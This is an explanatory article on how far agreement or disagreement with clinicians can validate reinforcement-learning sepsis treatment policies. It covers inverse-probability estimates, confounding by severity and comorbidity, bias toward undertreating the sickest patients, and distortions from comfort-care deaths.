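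Xu and colleagues score their policies by the chance of agreement given survival. A policy trained only on survival and death matched 25.4% of the joint doses given to survivors, while their own policy matched 27.7%. They took this as a sign that the first policy struggled to tell good treatment from patients' luck. But imitation alone raises this score, so the lower figure might only mean that the first policy imitated clinicians less. In the example above, a policy of never giving the drug scores 80.5% without using any information about the patients.

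### Reweighting the records for a single decision

When there is only one decision per patient, there is a direct way to estimate mortality under a policy. It uses only the patients whose treatment matched the policy's advice, but gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual for their condition. A severe patient who went without the drug, for example, has to stand in for the many similar patients who received it. The estimate is

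V = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × Yᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of patients, xᵢ is patient i's recorded condition, aᵢ is the treatment given and π(xᵢ) is the treatment the policy recommends. The term in square brackets is 1 if these treatments match and 0 if they don't. Yᵢ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and p is the clinician policy. This is called an inverse-probability estimator because it divides by the probability of the treatment. Its weights are the one-step version of those Gottesman and colleagues describe, for a policy that recommends one treatment with certainty.

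In the original example, clinicians withheld the drug from mild patients with probability 0.9, so each death among untreated mild patients counts as 1/0.9, and the 36 deaths count as 40. They withheld it from severe patients with probability 0.2, so each of the 16 deaths among untreated severe patients counts as five, making 80. The total is 120 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 12%, which is the true mortality. The method works because the untreated fifth of the severe patients, each counted five times, represents the whole severe group, and the same reasoning applies to the mild patients.

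The estimate is right only under several assumptions, and the example shows what happens when some of them fail.

- **The recorded condition includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.** With the hidden halves, a researcher who knows only the severity band counts the 10 deaths among untreated severe patients five times each, as 50. The estimate is then (40 + 50) / 1,000 = 9%, as if never treating would prevent a quarter of all deaths. A researcher who could tell the halves apart would count 7/0.35 = 20 deaths in one and 3/0.05 = 60 in the other, and get 12% again.
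- **Clinicians sometimes gave the policy's treatment to every kind of patient.** This is the requirement of support. If clinicians had never withheld the drug from the worse half, the records would contain nothing about those patients without it. The formula would miss their 60 deaths and return 6%. Weak support is a problem too. In the example, only three deaths in the worse half account for half of the estimated total, and if one of those patients had lived, the estimate would have been 10%.
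- **The estimated clinician policy is accurate.** If a researcher put the chance of withholding the drug from severe patients at 25% instead of 20% in the original example, the 16 deaths would count as 64 and the estimate would fall to 10.4%.
- **A recorded treatment means the same thing for every patient, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.** Four-hour records strain this assumption, because they do not capture how fast a patient received a dose.

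The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because the data cannot show whether it holds. The weights are also multiplied together across decisions, which makes the estimates much less stable for stays with many decisions.

### Two sedation policies with opposite results

The sedation study by Romero-Hernández and Camara shows how these problems affect real data. They trained two policies on hourly records from a dataset of 47,144 intensive care stays, to recommend doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One was trained only to reduce pain. The other was trained to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times as much weight on deaths. The training penalised both policies for departing from the doses clinicians had given, so, as expected, both agreed closely with clinicians overall.

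Closer agreement between clinicians' decisions and the learned policy was associated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy and lower mortality for the joint policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara concluded that a policy that ignores long-term outcomes may be unsafe.

They calculated one agreement score for each stay in the test data and correlated it with mortality, without adjusting for severity, age or anything else. Their comparison of agreement scores with the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses, suggests why adjustment matters. The pain-only policy tended to reinforce the doses typical of patients with many illnesses, while the joint policy moved away from those doses as the index rose, recommending less opioid and more sustained use of the sedative propofol.

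Patients with many other illnesses are more likely to die whatever sedation they get. Agreement with the pain-only policy could therefore be associated with higher mortality, and agreement with the joint policy with lower mortality, even if the choice of drug made no difference. In the example above, the policies of always and never giving a useless drug have opposite associations with mortality, but the same number of patients would die under each. This can happen even when average agreement is high, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores and can come from small differences between high scores.

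Testing the policies on new patients from the same database does not remove this confounding either. If clinicians dosed patients with more illnesses differently in the training data, they did so in the test data too. The joint policy's training may also have created some of the association between agreement and lower mortality, by teaching the policy to avoid doses that often came before a death.

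Some evidence besides the correlations supports the joint policy. For one patient with a comorbidity index of 21, it recommended lower opioid doses than the pain-only policy, which is consistent with clinical guidelines for fragile patients. Romero-Hernández and Camara also cite earlier studies in which combining opioids with propofol was associated with shorter stays and better ventilation outcomes than relying mainly on opioids, though those studies concern recovery rather than deaths. They acknowledge that their results are limited by confounding by indication, where the reason for choosing a drug also affects the outcome. It would be useful to compare agreement and mortality among patients with similar comorbidity scores, which they already had for the test patients.

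### Adjusting for severity with regression

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* does adjust for differences between patients. For each patient, the study averages the distance between the policy's actions and the clinician's over the stay. It then fits a logistic regression for death in hospital:

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × age + β₃ × SOFA + …

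The other variables are a comorbidity index, lactate, the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The coefficient β₁ is the association between disagreement and death among patients alike in all these respects. The study measures distance in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.48 means the odds of death are e^0.48 = 1.62 times as high for each standard deviation of extra disagreement.

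| Policy | β₁, Boston (95% interval) | β₁, Amsterdam (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 (0.40 to 0.55) | 0.54 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Learned from survival and death | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.70) |
| Random | –0.01 (–0.09 to 0.06) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.37) |

The random policy is a check on the learned policies' results, which would look less impressive if disagreement with the random policy were also linked to mortality. The study describes the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent in both databases, and concludes that general variation in treatment does not explain the results. That description fits mortality in Boston, but in Amsterdam the odds of death were 27% higher for each standard deviation of distance from the random policy, and the interval excludes zero. Even in Boston, greater distance from the random policy was associated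 with recovery from shock about four hours sooner. The random policy's doses do not depend on the patient, so these associations must come from the clinicians' doses. Either the doses affected the outcomes, or sicker patients received different doses in ways that the adjustment missed. The Amsterdam regression omitted the comorbidity index, which that database lacks.

The Boston result is also less reassuring than it looks, because patients who got none of a drug and patients who got the most are, on average, equally far from a random policy. Suppose the policy picks one of the drug's five levels at random. The average distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2 if the clinician gave level 0, 1.2 if the clinician gave level 2, and 2 again at level 4. Patients given none of the drug tend to be mildly ill, and those given the highest level tend to be severely ill, so their low and high mortality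 can cancel out in the regression. Gottesman and colleagues plotted gaps in actual doses instead of levels, which helps explain why distance from their random policy did track severity.

A policy of never treating would be a tougher comparison, because distance from it increases with every increase in dose, but the sepsis study did not include one. *DeepEN*, the study of tube feeding, also found no association between mortality and distance from a random policy after adjustment. It took this as evidence that its learned policy had captured something relevant to outcomes, but the same caution may apply to that conclusion.

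Timing is another problem, because the sepsis regression adjusts for SOFA at baseline, but the distance is averaged over up to 72 hours of treatment. Suppose two patients start with a SOFA score of 7. One gets steadily better on small doses. The other gets much worse on the second day, receives large doses that the policy would not have recommended, and dies. The regression treats them as equally ill and attributes the difference in outcome partly to disagreement. Adding later SOFA scores would not solve this, because they partly reflect the effects of earlier treatment, and adjusting for them could hide some of the benefit or harm that the study is meant to measure.

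The study's other results suggest that distance from the policy is related to severity. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 61 mL more fluid per four-hour step, and with more vasopressor. The study interprets this as a sign that its policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment, but the same association would appear if patients far from the policy needed more treatment. The coefficient for baseline SOFA is also lower in the regression with the learned policy (0.11) than in the one with the random policy (0.15), as would happen if distance from the learned policy captured part of the patients' severity.

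Even if the adjustment for confounding were perfect, the regression would not show that any particular change of dose would help. Its coefficient is an average over all patients and sizes of disagreement. If the regression uses absolute distances, it also treats a dose above the recommended one the same as a dose below it. In a 2018 study of the blood thinner heparin, Lin and colleagues ran a similar regression and found that disagreement with their policy was clearly associated with worse results, while severity scores seemed to make almost no difference. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* objects that such tests cannot rule out confounding and do not validate the policy's advice where it is far from what clinicians did.

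Researchers can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an adjusted result. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, discuss a study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock called OVISS, which used reinforcement learning to decide when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. OVISS projected lower mortality if clinicians followed the model, with an odds ratio of 0.81. Its E-value, the usual measure of sensitivity to hidden confounding, was 1.46. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

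E = RR + √(RR × (RR – 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, here 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, so the formula gives 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole result if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both the treatment and death. Murray and colleagues point out that OVISS did not capture antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Either factor could plausibly have associations that strong.

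They also compare the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, where the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when to start it, so a well-timed start might do better than the trial average. But a larger benefit than the trials found is a reason for caution when the data leave out major influences on survival.

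## What does disagreement mean in the sickest patients?

When a policy disagrees with clinicians about the sickest patients, it is often because the records contain too little about alternatives to aggressive treatment. Nearly all of these patients were treated aggressively and many died anyway, so a learned policy can end up recommending treatments that clinicians rarely tried. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in 2018, when the sepsis policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which made little clinical sense.

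### How a policy learns to undertreat

Suppose a state contains 200 patients in severe shock. Clinicians gave 198 of them high doses of vasopressor, and half of those patients died. With a reward of +100 for survival and –100 for death, the average return for high doses is 0. The other two got no vasopressor and both survived, so the average return for no vasopressor is +100. The program therefore recommends no vasopressor for anyone in severe shock.

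Two survivors are weak evidence, because even if 70% of such patients would die without the drug, two out of two would survive 9% of the time. The program also compares up to 25 actions in each state and picks the one with the highest average, so a single lucky result can make it pick the wrong one. If ten of the actions have two patients each and a true mortality of 50%, the chance that at least one of the ten has no deaths is 1 – 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The lucky action can be a high dose or a low one, but among the sickest patients the rare treatments are mostly the light ones, so the errors tend toward too little treatment (unless doctors had withdrawn treatment from some of these patients, which would make light treatment look worse).

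If every patient in the state received the drug, the program has no outcomes to average for withholding it. A program that keeps a table of values may leave the untried action at its starting value. If that value is zero, withholding the drug ranks above any treatment with a mortality above 50%. A neural network instead extrapolates from other patients, and the untreated patients in the records were mostly mild cases who lived. A program that learns only from old records can't correct either estimate, because the records contain no untreated patients in that state. A program that treated real patients would eventually correct the mistake, because untreated patients would die and the estimated value would fall.

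The direction of the error also depends on which treatments the policy can recommend. Gottesman and colleagues trained another policy that could decide only when to intubate patients, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned which patients needed more care but could not recommend any other treatment. The overuse disappeared when the team let the policy recommend fluids and vasopressors too.

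One remedy is to exclude treatments that clinicians were unlikely to give. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used one neural network to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each combination of settings, and another to pick the best of the likely ones. This stops the policy from choosing untried treatments. But where clinicians nearly all did the same thing, the policy must do it too, so high agreement among the sickest patients may come from the restriction rather than from what the policy learned about outcomes. The restriction also still allows a treatment that was fairly common but went mainly to the healthier patients in a state.

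### When milder and sicker patients share a state

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, the 2021 study whose fluid policy was closer to no intervention than to clinicians' care, examines that last problem. It found that learned policies are biased against aggressive treatment when a state mixes patients of different severity. The milder patients get less treatment and do better, so the learned policy recommends less treatment for everyone in the state.

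The earlier example of a severe band with two hidden halves shows how strong this bias can be. Mortality was 25% among patients who did not get the drug and 43.75% among those who did, although the drug had no effect. A program that treated the band as one state would withhold the drug from everyone. It would do the same even if the drug prevented a fifth of the deaths in each half. In that case, 25% of the better half and 75% of the worse half would die without the drug. Because most untreated patients come from the better half, their overall mortality would be about 31%, still below the treated patients' 43.75%.

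To reduce the bias, the study changed how it grouped patients. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement similar influence, including those that matter little. The study instead found the five weighted combinations of measurements most strongly related to treatment, survival and septic shock, and used them to group patients into 200 states. As a check, it compared the vasopressor doses clinicians gave to patients with and without shock in the same state, using the 15 states with the most septic shock. With ordinary clustering, typical doses differed widely between the two groups, so clinicians must have been responding to something the states left out. The difference was much smaller with the new grouping.

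The resulting policy chose the largest fluid volumes for septic shock more often than clinicians did, and the highest vasopressor doses less often. Some dissimilar patients still shared a state. Making the patients within each state more similar should reduce bias, but it doesn't show that the policy's advice for shock is right.

The study also relearned the values of all treatments on 100 resampled versions of the data, and on that basis rejected 69.9% of clinicians' decisions as worse than the policy's choice, with 99% confidence. Resampling measures how much the values vary by chance, but it cannot detect a bias that is present in every sample. Confounding can therefore lead a policy to disagree with most clinical decisions with high apparent confidence.

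### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In an early critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) also faulted the AI Clinician mainly for undertreatment. They started from an odd result in the original paper. In most of the 500 models, a policy that never gave either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' care.

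To find out why, they built their own version of the system with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to roughly 30% mortality. Yet for one patient whose case they plotted, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg.

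Jeter and colleagues blamed the evaluation method, which gives most weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice. So if a very sick patient dies despite full treatment, the death counts against the clinicians but barely counts against a policy that would have withheld treatment. In their words, the policy "does not get graded on the tough cases". For example, if 100 mild patients all go untreated and 5 die, while 100 severe patients all receive treatment and 50 die, the clinicians' mortality is 27.5%. A policy that never treats is evaluated only on the mild patients, so its estimated mortality is 5%.

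They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure may collapse and then recover after a doctor starts a vasopressor. The record may then show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor. A policy could learn from such records to overtreat, giving vasopressors to patients who don't need them, so the critique predicts errors in both directions.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the never-treat policy was misleading, because it reflected only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician's estimate was misleading in the same way. They argued that it would then have recommended no drugs most of the time, whereas on average it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They also pointed out that the critics had used a different model on different patients, and that one patient proves little.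 The example was also unusual, because the patient's own clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

The critique showed that a similar method can produce a policy with a high estimated value and alarming advice. It did not show how the AI Clinician itself would treat such a patient, as the reply correctly notes. The argument from average doses is limited, because a policy can give more vasopressor overall and still give too little to the sickest few. According to the reply itself, little can be inferred where the policy and the clinicians differ, so the evaluation is uninformative about the patients in dispute.

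### Scarce data or poor practice?

Raghu and colleagues had already found in 2017 that their learned policy differed from physicians' decisions for the sickest patients. At low and medium SOFA scores, both used vasopressors sparingly. At scores above 15, physicians used them heavily but the policy did not, which the researchers thought was probably because few patients had such high scores. Mortality among these patients was not lowest when physicians' doses matched the policy's. The researchers attributed this, too, to scarce data, and to the difficulty of learning a good policy for severe sepsis. They suggested not relying on the policy for these patients.

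Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *medDreamer* but explained it differently. They trained a policy partly on patients simulated by a model learned from the records of 21,233 adults with sepsis. At SOFA scores up to 5 and from 6 to 14, mortality was lowest where the policy's doses matched the clinicians', but at scores of 15 and above the pattern was inconsistent. They suggested that the inconsistency may be because current care for the sickest patients is suboptimal.

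The disagreement would count in the policy's favor if clinicians treated the sickest patients poorly and the policy's doses were better. In that case, patients who happened to get those doses should have done better than the rest, other things being equal, and the plot should have shown its usual dip. The missing dip doesn't refute the policy, since confounding can hide a benefit as easily as create the appearance of one, but it doesn't support the claim that clinicians were wrong.

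In the highest band, the medDreamer policy also never recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. A ceiling effect could explain part of this, because a policy cannot exceed clinicians who are already using the top dose level. A policy that undertreats the sickest patients would also produce this pattern, although this one did increase vasopressors as severity rose. It recommended fluids very sparingly, which the team presented as a new perspective on giving less.

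By contrast, the learned policies in *Smart Imitator* used more vasopressor than clinicians did, although both increased its use as severity rose. The study cites clinical trials in support of higher use. Undertreatment is therefore a known risk of learning from these records, but it does not always occur.

Policies trained on similar data can disagree with clinicians in opposite directions. The 2024 ventilator policy recommended high tidal volumes (the amount of air in each breath) more often than clinicians used them, at every SOFA level. The medDreamer team, which included some of the same researchers, trained a ventilator policy on the same number of patients (21,595) from the same database, and it generally recommended lower tidal volumes than clinicians used. The two policies cannot both be right about the same patients. In the 2024 study, the median first SOFA score was 2 and three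 quarters of patients started at 4 or below, so its results for scores above 15 probably rest on very few people.

### Policies that leave some patients to clinicians

If a policy is unreliable for some patients, clinicians could keep treating those patients as before. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) tested this idea by SOFA band in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They trained a neural network to predict how a patient's measurements would change over the next four hours. They then took a policy that imitated clinicians and improved it on simulated patients, in small steps to keep it close to current practice.

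The simulation was less accurate at both ends of the severity scale, because very sick patients change unpredictably and the data on mild cases contain little signal. The team therefore combined the learned policy with the clinician policy in different severity bands. They estimated the value of each combination by reweighting the records, by combining reweighting with a model of expected returns, and by using that kind of model alone. Higher values are better, and the average return in the actual records was 9.90.

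| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | Reweighting | Reweighting and model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
| Learned | Learned | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| Clinicians | Learned | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| Learned | Clinicians | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

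Under the first two methods, the best combination uses the learned policy only at medium severity. Using it only at low and high severity is worse than leaving all treatment decisions to clinicians. Raghu and colleagues suggested that clinicians may follow set protocols that work well for mild and very severe patients, while practice varies more in between. That variation would give a policy more to learn from at medium severity, and more room to improve on average care.

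The advice to leave the sickest patients to clinicians can rest on two different beliefs. In 2017 the team was concerned that the policy had too little data. In 2018 they added that clinicians might already be treating these patients well. The estimates can't show which is true, because either a weak policy or strong clinicians would make the learned policy look worse for these patients.

The differences in the table are also uncertain. The published values have no margins of error, and the model-only method found almost no difference between the combinations. Leaving a band to clinicians also makes the estimate easier, because the records show directly what happened under their care. Patients move between bands too, so a policy might treat a patient at a score of 14 and hand over to clinicians at 16, after its own decisions had affected the patient's condition.

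Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, built clinicians' choices into the learning process only for patients with SOFA scores below 5, and left sicker patients to the learned policy. They argued that clinicians are more reliable than a learned policy in mild cases, but that the best treatment for severe sepsis is so unsettled that there is little expertise to use. This is nearly the opposite of the 2017 advice. They also cited earlier work by Raghu and colleagues as showing that mild patients survive more often when the policy's and clinicians' choices are similar, but in the 2017 plots by severity, mortality among patients scoring below 5 hardly varied with the dose.

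Wu and colleagues estimated survival under their policy at 97.81% with clinicians' guidance and 97.49% without it, compared with 83.26% under clinicians. In a second database, guidance raised the estimate from 94.62% to 95.83%. These gains are small compared with the effect of an ordinary modelling choice in the same study, where reducing the number of measurements from 45 to 37 raised another policy's estimated survival from 89.35% to 96.48%. The 97.81% estimate would also mean that adjusting two drugs could prevent 87% of deaths, which is hard to believe. The results are therefore poor evidence that the sickest patients are the right ones to entrust to a policy.

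### What a SOFA score leaves out

All these divisions assume that a SOFA score identifies the patients for whom a policy is unreliable. But the score measures organ failure at one time, and choosing a treatment requires more information. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a 2019 article, points out that no clinician could choose a vasopressor dose well without knowing about a patient's heart disease and what had happened in the past 24 hours.

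The SOFA score leaves out long-term illness. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a score of 10 and a weak heart. Another patient with the same score and a healthy heart may cope with a litre of fluid that would flood her lungs. The score also doesn't show whether a patient is improving or getting worse. If the woman's score was 14 yesterday, she is recovering and her doctors may be reducing her drugs, but if it was 6, she is deteriorating quickly and they may need to act before the next four-hour step.

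Adding up SOFA points also hides conflicts between treatments for different organs. Low blood pressure and failing lungs both raise the total, but more fluid might help the first and worsen the second. A patient with the same total from liver and clotting problems doesn't present this dilemma. Some evidence suggests that the complexity of a case is a better marker of weak recommendations than its SOFA score.

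Some policies use information that the SOFA bands leave out. The 2018 policy used measurements from the current and three previous time steps. The 2021 study included the treatments of the past 12 hours, because two patients with identical measurements may be in very different condition if only one is on treatment. The 2021 study also built a mortality index that predicted death better than SOFA. Two of the index's four most important measurements, lactate and blood urea, are not part of the SOFA score. Disagreement within a band may therefore reflect real differences between patients that the comparison by SOFA does not show.

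### The same agreement rate in two bands

An overall agreement rate can hide these problems, and the same rate can mean very different things in different risk bands. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in a low-risk band and 1,000 in a high-risk band, with one decision per patient about whether to give a vasopressor. As in the earlier example of chance agreement, the policy and the clinicians each withhold it from 95% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk patients. They agree on 92% of patients in each band.

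| | Low-risk band | High-risk band |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Patients in disagreement | 80 | 80 |
| Mortality among them under clinicians' treatment | 2% | 50% |
| Deaths among them under clinicians' treatment | 1.6 | 40 |
| Extra deaths if the policy's choice raises their risk by a fifth | 0.3 | 8 |

Agreement between the policy and clinicians, measured by kappa, is much higher in the high-risk band than in the low-risk band. But if the policy's choices raised or lowered the risk of death by a fifth, disagreements in the high-risk band could cause or prevent 25 times as many deaths as those in the low-risk band.

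The records may also be least informative for the sickest patients, where the stakes are highest. Suppose a hospital has records of 3,000 low-risk and 300 high-risk patients, and clinicians gave 5% of each group the treatment that the policy recommends. Mortality under that treatment can then be estimated from 150 low-risk patients, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but from only 15 high-risk patients. If about half of those 15 died, the treatment's true mortality in high-risk patients could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%, even before allowing for confounding.

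## What does disagreement mean in patients who died?

A death does not show that the treatment was wrong, so a policy's disagreement with the care of a patient who died is not enough to show that the policy is better. Some patients would have died under any treatment. A different treatment would have saved others, but it may not be the one the policy recommends.

### Four types of patient

Suppose the clinician and the policy choose different treatments for a patient. The patient would either survive or die under each treatment, so there are four possible types of patient. Huang and Jiang (2026) use this classification in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* to compare treating patients with not treating them, but it works equally well for comparing a clinician's choice with a policy's.

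| Type | Clinician's treatment | Policy's treatment | Effect of following the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivor | Lives | Lives | None |
| Never-survivor | Dies | Dies | None |
| Protected | Dies | Lives | A life saved |
| Harmed | Lives | Dies | A life lost |

A patient who died after the clinician's treatment either would also have died under the policy's treatment (a never-survivor) or would have survived under it (a protected patient). The record can't show which, because it contains no outcome for the treatment the patient didn't receive. Likewise, a survivor could be someone who would have lived under either treatment (an always-survivor) or someone who would have died under the policy's.

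Even a perfect randomised trial would not settle this. In the earlier example, 10% of patients die with treatment A and 20% with treatment B. A might save 10 of every 100 patients and harm none, or it might save all 20 who would die with B and kill 10 others who would have lived. Mortality rates are the same in both cases because they reflect only the difference between lives saved and lives lost. Among patients who died after B, A might therefore have saved half or all of them.

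Researchers can determine the numbers by assuming that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. In the example, A would then save exactly half of the patients who died after B, though researchers could not identify which ones. Huang and Jiang make this assumption for mechanical ventilation in very ill sepsis patients, and acknowledge that it may not hold if a treatment carries real risks. The assumption is harder to defend for a policy that gives some patients more of a drug and others less, because both too much and too little can be fatal.

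### How many deaths could treatment have prevented?

Suppose 100 patients died, and 80 of them would have died on any dose of fluids and vasopressors. Suppose also that two policies disagree with the clinicians about different patients.

| | Disagreement in the 80 unavoidable deaths | Disagreement in the 20 avoidable deaths | Overall disagreement | Most lives it could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
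| Policy 1 | 60 | 5 | 65% | 5 |
| Policy 2 | 16 | 18 | 34% | 18 |

Policy 2 could have saved more than three times as many patients as policy 1, even though a researcher looking for disagreement in patients who died would prefer policy 1. Even 18 is an upper limit, because a different treatment would save a patient only if it worked.

The figure of 80 is not extreme. In *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* (Rhee, Jones and colleagues, 2019), clinicians reviewed the records of 300 sepsis patients who had died in six US hospitals or been discharged from them to hospice. They judged 264 of the deaths (88%) unpreventable, 25 possibly preventable and 11 definitely or probably preventable. On admission, 40% of the patients already had a condition that would have qualified them for hospice care, most often advanced cancer.

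The reviewers also listed 42 major errors behind the 36 potentially preventable deaths. Most were late or unsuitable antibiotics, or delays in removing the source of infection. None was a wrong dose of fluid or vasopressor, although the reviewers had instructions to look for late or inadequate fluids. A policy that adjusts only fluids and vasopressors could not have corrected any of these errors. Tan and colleagues estimated that their six-treatment policy would prevent 39% of deaths in the Boston records, over three times the share that the reviewers thought better hospital care of any kind might prevent.

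The comparison is not decisive, because the reviewers judged care against existing guidelines. If the guidelines recommend poor doses, a better policy could save patients whose deaths looked unpreventable. The reviewers also did not always agree on which deaths were preventable, and at one of the three sites their agreement stayed below the study's target even after retraining. According to a commentary cited in the Norwegian study *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths*, the six hospitals in the reviewers' study followed sepsis guidelines much more closely than most, so other hospitals may have more preventable deaths.

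### When doctors stop trying to prolong life

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit treatment. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a study of 37 units in 17 European countries, in which doctors withheld or withdrew life support from 76% of dying patients. When doctors first limited a patient's treatment, the patient was on vasopressors in 59% of cases. Among patients who died or had their treatment limited, the share whose treatment doctors withdrew ranged from 5% in one country to 69% in another.

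These decisions can create disagreement unrelated to the quality of treatment. Suppose that on her third day the woman with pneumonia agrees with her doctors that further life support would only prolong her dying. They stop the vasopressor and keep her comfortable. Her blood pressure falls, her lactate rises and she dies. A policy trained only to maximize survival would recommend a high dose throughout. The record then contains several disagreements followed by a death, and her doctors appear to have undertreated her.

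The effect can be large. Suppose the policy agrees with clinicians on 70% of decisions for every patient while they are trying to prolong life. Each patient who dies has 18 recorded decisions, and in 60% of these patients the last three come after a switch to comfort care, where the policy always disagrees. Agreement is then 70% among survivors and 63% among patients who died. This is the hoped-for pattern, even though the policy agreed with clinicians equally often in both groups before the switch. The disagreements at the end also raise the U-curve on the side where patients received less than the policy recommended.

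The AI Clinician's rule for excluding such patients misses those who never had a vasopressor and died after doctors withdrew a ventilator, and those who died more than 24 hours after the recorded data ended. It can also introduce bias, because it selects patients by outcome. Suppose 100 patients come off vasopressors at the end of the data and 10 die within a day, five in comfort care and five because their doctors stopped the drug too soon. The rule removes all ten, so stopping the drug looks safer than it was.

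When Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician for *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), they found a patient whom the rule had missed. He had collapsed because of a large lung tumor. Twelve days after the recorded data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The team simulated his stay five times under the learned policy, and each time the model predicted that he would be alive after 90 days. They thought different doses of fluid and vasopressor would have been very unlikely to change his course. He isn't typical, because they picked him for the large gap between the model's prediction and what happened. But his case shows how a policy can appear to save a patient who would have died under any of the treatments being compared.

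### A model that copied the withdrawal of treatment

A policy that imitates clinicians has the opposite problem, because it may learn to treat patients less when they get much worse. Ren and Liao (2026) call this toxic mimicry in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*.

MedDT and HCT-RL, two models trained on the Boston records, recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor using data from the past 24 hours of a patient's stay. MedDT learned to reproduce clinicians' doses, and its inputs included the doses they had already given. HCT-RL's inputs excluded earlier doses. Its training gave less weight to clinicians' most common choices and penalised high value estimates for treatments that the records did not support.

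MedDT did better than HCT-RL by the usual measures. The average squared error between its doses and the clinicians' was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.29 against 63.43). Ren and Liao then artificially changed the patients' measurements and observed how each model's doses responded.

| Audit | Change to the measurements | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
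| Irrelevant noise | Random changes to creatinine, a marker of kidney function | Average change in dose 0.060 | Average change in dose 0.032 |
| Lactate | Lactate set at 15 levels, from low to very high | Rank correlation with dose –0.67 | Rank correlation with dose +1.00 |
| Worsening shock | Blood pressure lowered alone, then with heart rate and lactate rising | Almost the same response both times | Vasopressor rose faster the second time |

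The lactate audit is the most direct test for toxic mimicry. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so treatment should generally increase as lactate rises. HCT-RL's recommended treatment rose by about 10% from the lowest lactate level to the highest, while MedDT's fell by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme levels. Ren and Liao concluded that MedDT had learned this pattern from dying patients, whose lactate was very high when their doctors reduced treatment.

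The researchers also applied both models to the newer Boston database without retraining them. There, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when low blood pressure came with other signs of shock than when it occurred alone. They did not repeat the lactate audit on this database.

The audits reveal a fault hidden by low error, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The records had no labels for comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not check whether patients receiving it had caused the fault. A more convincing test would be to remove patients with documented comfort care, retrain MedDT and see whether its response to lactate turned positive. The two models also differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

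The audits have problems too. Creatinine may be relevant after all, because failing kidneys make it harder to clear extra fluid. The lactate audit measured the combined size of the two doses, so it can't show that MedDT cut vasopressors in particular. It also changed lactate while holding everything else fixed, which creates patients unlike any in the data. A correlation of +1.00 means only that treatment never fell as lactate rose, not that a 10% increase was enough.

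Ren and Liao designed both the audits and the model that passed them, and they tested only two models. Independent teams would need to run the audits on other policies to show how common the problem is. Ren and Liao present passing the audits as a safety requirement for a policy, not as evidence that it would improve survival.

### Medical dead-ends

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, tried to work out when a death became unavoidable. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Following the learned policy instead of the clinicians' decision might therefore have saved a patient only if the two disagreed before the patient reached a dead-end.

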